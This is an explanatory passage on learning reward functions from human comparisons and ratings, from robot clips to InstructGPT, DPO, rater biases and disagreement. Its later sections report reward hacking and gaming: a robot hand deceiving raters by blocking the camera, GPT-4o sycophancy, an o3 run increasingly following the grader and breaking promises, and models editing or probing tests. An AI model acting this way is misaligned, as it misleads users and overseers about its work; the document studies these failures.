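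In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or carried a points penalty. People who were just doing the task took short routes. Those who were demonstrating it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. A program that assumes people act efficiently would infer that they were either clumsy or fond of coloured tiles.

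Ho and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on both kinds of route. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing, even though their demonstrations violate its assumption that people are only doing the task. The improvement came from giving the demonstrators a different instruction, with no change to the algorithm.

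## Teaching simulated robots and game players by comparing video clips

A demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Hardly anyone could control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most people can recognize one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a system for such tasks that shows people pairs of short video clips, asks which clip is better, and fits a reward function to the answers. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, without giving either access to the score.

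*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz surveyed the field two years later. In Akrour's later systems, people compared whole runs, and the systems handled only small problems in which the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used short clips in 2012, but generated the answers with their own mathematical model of a person. Christiano and colleagues combined real raters with large neural networks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team in less than ten times the human time, because each clip lasted only one or two seconds.

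### The loop, step by step

The system has a policy and a reward model, both neural networks. The policy starts by acting at random. A program cuts recordings of its behaviour into clips and selects pairs for a person to compare. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the pairs marked "can't tell" and refits the reward model to the other answers. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can. As the policy's behaviour changes, the person gets new kinds of clips to compare. These processes run in parallel, so the policy's training continues while the person answers.

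To predict an answer, the reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds these up into a partial return. (Whether people really judge clips this way is a separate dispute.) The two partial returns go into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives P(A), the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits what happened:

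loss = −Σ [μ(A) · ln P(A) + μ(B) · ln P(B)]

The sum runs over the recorded comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are ½. If the model predicts an 80% chance of A, the comparison adds 0.22 to the loss when the person chooses A and 1.61 when they choose B. A tie adds 0.92, compared with 0.69 if the model had predicted 50%.

Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference between the clips grows. Real raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted chance of picking A from P(A) to 0.9 × P(A) + 0.05. If the model scores A 10 points higher than B and the person picks B, the plain formula adds 10 to the loss and the adjusted one adds 3, so a single mistake does less damage to the reward model.

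The reward model is an ensemble that averages the predictions of three networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers may appear twice and others not at all. The predictions tend to be similar where the answers leave little doubt and to differ elsewhere. To choose questions, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and keeps those on which the three predictions vary most.

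The comparisons don't determine what constant, if any, should be added to the reward at every step, so the program normalizes the predicted rewards to average zero. Christiano and colleagues also made all episodes the same length, because ending an episode whenever the robot falls over reveals part of the goal. Equal lengths also make the undetermined constant harmless, since no policy can collect more of it by lasting longer.

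### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Most of the test tasks already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the system and used to measure its performance. Contractors read a short description of each task, then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. For reference, the researchers also used a synthetic rater, a program that always chooses the clip with the higher hidden reward.

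On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the hidden reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

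The seven Atari games were harder. The 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. With only 3,300 synthetic answers, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but it never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human answers, it failed to get past the first level of Qbert. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between people and the synthetic rater mean little.

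People judged only a tiny part of what the policies did. In the Atari games, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, a total of 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

The backflip tested the method's purpose, because the robot's standard reward function did not reward backflips. The robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours in the meantime. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and found the resulting backflip much less elegant. They used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward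 on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Atari driver to keep level with other cars. They made all these comparisons themselves, so the backflip does not show what an untrained rater could teach in an hour.

### What the raters could see

In two tasks, people's answers led to better results than answers that matched the hidden reward exactly. Contractors comparing clips of a robot called Ant were instructed to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this proved more useful than a similar bonus in the hidden reward. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. Raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from much earlier.

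Qbert shows the opposite. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge, even though contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it.

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. These ablations used synthetic answers, so they test how much information a comparison provides, and only indirectly how well people can judge it. Comparing single frames instead of clips worked much worse for the robots, even though a synthetic rater cannot be confused by a still picture. The time human raters needed is a second reason for using clips. They took some time to understand even a very short clip, and for longer clips judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which this proportion held.

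In another ablation, people gave all their answers at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on endlessly. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that when the answers stop early, the reward model has to extrapolate to situations nobody has judged, and may rate them far too highly. People can correct such a mistake only if they see it, so they need to keep judging new clips as the policy changes.

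The researchers also replaced comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, neither was consistently better. They had chosen comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores, but this ablation used synthetic answers, so it cannot confirm that.

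In the clearest failure of perception, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to hold the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to have a grip. OpenAI reports that adding thick white lines to the picture solved the problem by helping raters judge depth. The 10% allowance could not have solved it, because it covers only random mistakes, and everyone watching from that camera would tend to make the same mistake. Collecting more answers would have reinforced it.

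### How much the method knew about people

The system contains very little knowledge of people. Its choice rule comes from psychology, but the 10% error rate is a rough assumption that none of the ablations tests. Clip length is the main setting that the researchers based on observations of raters.

The researchers also instructed raters to judge clips roughly as a model based on partial return assumes they do. The instructions told them to select the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only what they saw in it, and to ignore how the player had got into that situation.

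On most of the tasks, this was good enough. If people's answers were at worst about half as efficient as perfect ones, correcting for their random errors might have cut the number of questions by up to half. That would have been useful, but it would not have changed what the system could learn. The gains on Ant and Enduro came from people's understanding of the tasks and required no theory of how people choose. A better theory might have helped with Qbert and the grasping hand, but it would have needed to describe what people can see and follow in a clip, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves out.

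### Ratings in place of comparisons

Somebody who compares two bad clips cannot say that both are bad. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore showed people one clip at a time and asked them to put it in a class such as "bad" or "good". Their choice model scales the predicted returns to lie between 0 and 1 and places boundaries between the classes. With two classes and a boundary at B, it simplifies to

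P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(R − B))

where R is the clip's scaled return and k is higher for more consistent raters. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed standard in place of the second clip. The program sets B so that it calls as many clips good as the person did, which allows for strict and lenient raters.

Twenty people each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them on one of three robot tasks, including the backflip. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. Because each comparison covers two clips, they still got through more clips when comparing. The policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. With only six or seven people per task, this is modest evidence.

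These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that people are more consistent when they compare. Christiano and colleagues had numerical scores in mind, and sorting clips into two classes is much easier than giving each one a number. When a member of White's team rated clips, scales with three to seven classes worked better than those with two or eight.

White's model is based on the assumption that all the clips in a class have similar returns. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) dropped that assumption and used only the order of the classes. Their program picks one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the ratings. The eight participants in their study used from 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar hidden rewards.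 The new method still learned faster than White's and reached higher returns on both tasks. On six other tasks, with simulated ratings, it matched or beat comparison-based methods.

Kharyal and colleagues also used an idea from research on patients' quality of life, that people's standards shift as their circumstances change. Early in training, their program sorts poor clips into several classes, and it merges these classes once the robot improves. They tested this only with simulated ratings, which don't reflect shifting standards unless programmed to. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) instead assumes that raters partly sort clips into classes and partly judge them on a continuous scale, and it trains the reward model on both.

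### Choosing better questions

Selecting pairs of clips by disagreement was one of the weaker parts of the 2017 system. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two reward models predict a 55% and a 45% chance that a person will prefer clip A, and for another pair they predict 95% and 5%. They favour different clips in both cases, so a program that counts only which clip each model favours treats the pairs alike. But in the first case both models expect the person to answer almost at random, so the answer will hardly show which model is right. A rule called information gain takes this into account:

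gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits. The gain is about 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second. The rule therefore gives priority to questions that, according to the choice model, people can answer reliably.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested several rules for choosing questions with five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random questions with all five. Their own method tracks uncertainty in a small part of the network's parameter space and ran about five times faster than an ensemble. But the policies trained on the resulting reward models were about equally good whichever method was used. The main tests also used synthetic answers.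 With answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the raters.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) likewise avoids the extra computation of an ensemble, by estimating uncertainty only in the last layer of a single network. Choosing comparisons cleverly does not always help, though. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tests such selection on language models, notes that simple methods can be surprisingly competitive when a model has already learned a great deal.

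A question can also be informative in theory but hard for a person to answer. To make comparisons easier, *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects clips in which the robot moves a lot and pairs those that go in clearly different directions. It also gives the robot a bonus for exploring situations that the rater seems to like. Across six simulated tasks, the best version succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 70% for the best rival method. On one task it needed 250 answers where the others needed 1,000 or more. But a program supplied the answers from the hidden reward, and every pair is equally easy for such a program to compare. The experiment shows that the selected clips are useful for learning, but the claim that people find them easier to compare remains untested.

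*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most research on human preferences in robotics uses a scripted rater instead of people because human raters cost too much. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their inventors. The substitution can be fairly harmless. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score fell only from 78.6 with a scripted rater to 75.5 with people, though on one walking task it fell from 108 to 91.

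Some developers now have AI models do the comparing. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists this approach alongside human feedback. According to *SPEAR* (2026), models that interpret both images and text are promising judges, but they are fallible and costly enough that the choice of questions still matters.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, went further than most in modelling the rater, by accounting for the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a person. The robot identifies the neglected feature, discards what it had inferred about it from the demonstrations, and asks about it instead. It also tells the person to focus on that feature.

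Their choice model weights each feature's contribution by how much attention the rater gives it. Suppose clip A scores 2 points lower than clip B for the laptop and 1 point higher for the distance to the person. A rater who attends to both features prefers A 27% of the time, while one who attends only to the distance prefers it 73% of the time. A standard model would infer that the two raters want different things, although they differ only in what they attend to.

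In simulation, discarding the misleading conclusions improved the results by 13% on average after five questions, and by up to 30.8%. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer ten questions per task with and without each improvement. Both improvements made the learned rewards more accurate, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

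This is better evidence that knowledge of people can improve reward learning than anything in the 2017 experiments, because real people answered the same number of questions under each condition. But the study was small and the setting was favourable. The researchers told the program which feature had been neglected, and they gave participants the goals used to measure the result. Some participants also disliked having to concentrate on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The simulations suggest that this objection was reasonable. When only one feature needed attention, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others.

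## Reward models for language assistants

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. It is therefore already a policy, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training on web pages makes the model good at predicting how a web page continues, but people who type in a request often want something else. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began to address this problem with the loop of comparing, fitting and training that had worked for video clips.

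### From story endings to instructions

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Raters read a book excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive. The researchers used Luce's rule to fit the reward model to these choices, and about 5,000 choices were enough. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

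A program can also measure how positive a text is, so the researchers trained another model on the output of a product-review classifier. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. Even for a quality as simple as cheerfulness, the human choices contained information that the classifier missed.

Summaries were harder, largely because of the raters. Ziegler's project collected their answers continuously during training, which made it difficult to catch careless work in time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected answers in large batches instead. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and checked how often the raters agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

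The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on such comparisons, and people preferred its summaries to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from single tasks to almost anything a customer might ask. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. First, they trained it to imitate example responses to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used a further 31,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to produce responses that the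 reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, which are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping the comparisons from each ranking together solved the problem.

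Raters preferred responses from the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. On tasks such as summarizing, where the response should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

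Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligns the model to a specific group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers", who had to guess what the customers behind the prompts wanted. The researchers also told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because they cared about these most. A reward model that predicted the training choices perfectly would therefore still have learned the wrong priorities.

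### The penalty for drifting

All three projects trained the policy on the reward minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the model in training, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over responses written by the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

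Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries. At that value, raising a response's probability from 1% to 10% lowers its reward by 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. Raising the probability of a string of gibberish from one in a billion to 10% lowers its reward by 1.84 points. The penalty lets the model choose among responses that were already plausible, but discourages implausible ones. Without the penalty, Ziegler's model earned high rewards for happiness with phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

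While the researchers slept, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had instructions to score sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write nothing else. The penalty still worked, so the text was fluent English.

Over-optimization is a less dramatic failure that occurs without any bug. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting policy, and asked people to judge the summaries. At first the summaries improved. As the policies drifted further, the predicted reward kept rising but people's approval fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

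This happens because training favours high scores, including mistaken ones. Suppose a reward model is right about 999 responses in 1,000 and greatly overrates the last one. A policy that picks at random will rarely produce the overrated response, but one that maximises the score will always produce it. So a reward model can be accurate on average and still be a bad target for training. More data improves accuracy only slowly. In Stiennon's experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8.

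The penalty protects against every kind of error, including wrong assumptions about how people choose, but it corrects none of them. It also limits how much the policy can improve where the reward model is right.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the penalty makes it possible to skip the reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result, that the policy with the highest expected reward after the penalty is

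π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ · e^(r/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses start at 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, the best policy gives them 73% and 27%. With β at 0.5, it gives them 88% and 12%.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

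r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h(A) − h(B))), where h(y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

In the example, h is ln(0.73/0.5), or 0.38, for the first response and ln(0.27/0.5), or −0.62, for the second. The difference is 1, the original difference in reward. A program can therefore adjust the language model until this formula makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible. This takes only ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

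The constant that comparisons cannot determine does not matter here. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They also show that, under mild assumptions, the new formula can represent every reward function that can be distinguished under the Bradley–Terry model.

They tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the method's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the three OpenAI projects. Human raters preferred the new method's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the new method with making training much simpler and more stable.

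This progress came from algebra and left the assumption about people unchanged. If raters' choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the error now goes straight into the language model, with no separate reward model to inspect first. Some later methods, such as KTO and humanline, change the psychological assumptions.

### What raters reward

Ziegler's summarization model shows how a policy can learn a rater's shortcut. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, including 98% of its sentences on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts, though they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

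The researchers instructed raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and a rater can check it quickly by looking for it in the source. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, they found 26 and 29 accurate, respectively, so the raters had not been fooled about the facts. But the raters had rewarded copied sentences, which were easy to check, while the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words.

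Length is another such feature. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. It did for 83% of the edits, and a second group of people preferred the improved version for 84%. When the edit shortened the summary, these figures fell to 63% for the reward model and 76% for people. The reward model had therefore exaggerated a link between length and quality in its data. When the researchers corrected for length, their larger summarization model's advantage over the human-written summaries shrank by about 5 percentage points, though people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

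Agreement with the user is harder to correct for, because a good response often agrees. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. They had GPT-4 label how the responses differed in 15,000 human comparisons, then calculated which differences predicted which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors.

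They also wrote prompts in which a user states a common misconception. The reward model behind the assistant Claude 2 scored a well-written response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It preferred the correction more often when it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the response that agreed with the user almost half the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These mistakes all favour agreeing with the user, so, as with the grasping hand, collecting more answers would not average them out.

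A confident tone can hide errors in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more or less assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark the mistakes. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the more assertive responses, judging by the researchers' own careful marking.

A single comparison rarely reveals which feature the rater cared about. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The rater chose the second response, which was correct, longer and more cautious. A reward model can fit that choice by rewarding any of these features, and only other comparisons can show which of them the rater valued.

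These problems reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of several changes in the update was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

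OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its usual tests had not detected the problem. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the test and trial results were good. The thumbs-up ratings may well have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, but OpenAI mistakenly treated them as a measure of what was good for users. Fitting a more accurate choice model to the same ratings would have repeated this mistake.

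### When raters disagree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. One explanation is that they all wanted the same thing and each picked the better response 84% of the time, since two such raters would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. The agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but, on each question, 84% of raters preferred one response and 16% preferred the other. In the first case the minority answers are errors to average away, but in the second they are real preferences that the reward model won't reflect.

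Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they received. Their main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on a mix of such answers ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower.

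Suppose a chatbot can answer a delicate medical question bluntly, answer it gently or refuse to answer. Sixty percent of raters rank the blunt answer first, the gentle one second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the gentle answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last. Each row of the table shows how often raters choose one response over each of the others.

| Response | Over blunt | Over gentle | Over refusal | Average |
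|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the blunt answer to each of the others, but the gentle one has the highest average win rate. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for the blunt answer, 1.55 for the gentle one and 0 for the refusal. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer the gentle answer to the blunt one, although 60% actually prefer the blunt one.

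The gentle answer, which many people would call a sensible compromise, wins only because the data include the refusal. Without the refusal, the blunt answer would have won. Each group of raters may roughly obey Luce's rule, but the mixture of groups does not, so the ranking of two good responses can depend on which bad ones the developer happened to include.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If everyone in the majority falsely claims to prefer the refusal to the gentle answer, the gentle answer's average falls to 40%, the refusal's rises to 50%, and the blunt answer wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a chatbot therefore have a reason to lie.

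Borda counts also ignore how much each person gains or loses. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and each loses 1 point when the assistant mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 10. On average, students gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. But answers that mention the grant lose four comparisons out of five, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

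Numerical ratings would solve this in principle, because fitting them by least squares recovers the average benefit. But Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and given them up, because good raters used the scale differently from one another and their standards drifted as the model's writing changed. Later work on robots simulated this kind of drift.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cites a caution from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that an election has few candidates, while a chatbot can give a practically endless variety of responses, which change during training. So the Borda count describes a tendency of real systems more than their exact behaviour.

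Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model had no information about which aim each rater had judged, but it predicted a wide range of scores where the two aims conflict. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful help) work by setting these aims against each other. When the researchers lowered the scores of responses with a wide predicted range, the reward model favoured jailbroken responses much less often.

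Another remedy is to record who is answering. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, and had them rate responses in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. Researchers can use such data to train a reward model that takes the person into account. They still have to decide how much weight each person should get, which is a question of fairness that they can't answer by studying how people choose.

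### Models that follow the grader

A policy can earn high rewards by doing what its developers intend, or by predicting what the grader will score highly and doing that. (The grader can be a reward model, a set of tests or any other automatic check.) As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching what the policy does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency "reward-seeking" and presents a way to measure it.

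In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards one way of writing a piece of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code. If each copy writes in the style it was taught the grader rewards, rather than the style it was taught users prefer, the model is following the grader.

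The documents had to contrast the two parties' preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. Putting the information in the prompt would not have worked either, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the developer or the user. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the developer on all four sets of tasks. The model trained to please the user seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of the four, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

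They then applied the method to four stages of one training run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during the run, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the rise was not just a greater responsiveness to documents in general.

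In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after training on each set of documents.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

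The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the largest effect was to make it honest when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluation that visibly rewards honesty could therefore make such a model look much more trustworthy than it is elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained it on coding tasks. On short programming tasks, it shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

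The evidence on how the tendency grows comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. But if the finding is general, it limits what better models of people can achieve. A more accurate reward model would narrow the gap between what the grader scores highly and what people want. It would not show whether the policy is pursuing what people want or a high score, because a policy that predicts an accurate grader will behave as people want while the grader is present.

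### Checkable rewards and AI judges

The grader in the o3 experiments was supposed to be a program that checks code. Developers now rely heavily on such verifiable rewards, where a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Because no human has to choose anything, the reward doesn't depend on a choice model that could be wrong, and the case for studying how people choose is weaker for these tasks.

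Writing a reward function by hand is still difficult. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code, much as a fast trip was a proxy for a good delivery of tea. Redwood's models passed by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests, and that METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for this model than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

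Many requests to assistants also have no answer to check. When contractors sorted InstructGPT's prompts by type, about 57% were requests to write something or suggest ideas, and only about 18% were classification tasks or questions with answers. Coding has since become a far more important use, so the proportions must be different today. But DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model made checkable rewards prominent in 2025, still used reward models of human preference to train R1 for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

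For such requests, developers increasingly use a language model to compare responses. People write the criteria, and the model applies them to as many pairs as the developer can afford. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when comparing summaries, agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. When the two summaries were close in quality, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 67% to 70% of the time, and two humans agreed 65% of the time. When one summary was clearly worse, the rates were about 85% and 87%.

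GPT-4's verdict depended on the wording of the question, however. When asked only which summary covered the important points better, it preferred those from direct preference optimization to PPO's 47% of the time. When also asked to consider which was more concise, it preferred them 54% of the time. The researchers could choose between the two wordings only because they had also asked people, who preferred the new method's summaries 58% of the time and liked long, repetitive summaries less than GPT-4 did.

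AI judges therefore reduce the number of human answers a developer needs, but make each one matter more, because a bias in the judge affects every comparison it makes. Someone has to find out where the judge disagrees with people, and where people's own verdicts are a poor guide, as when they prefer flattering or confidently wrong responses. This work is more like experimental psychology than fitting a reward model, because it involves varying one feature of a response at a time and observing what people choose.

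## Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

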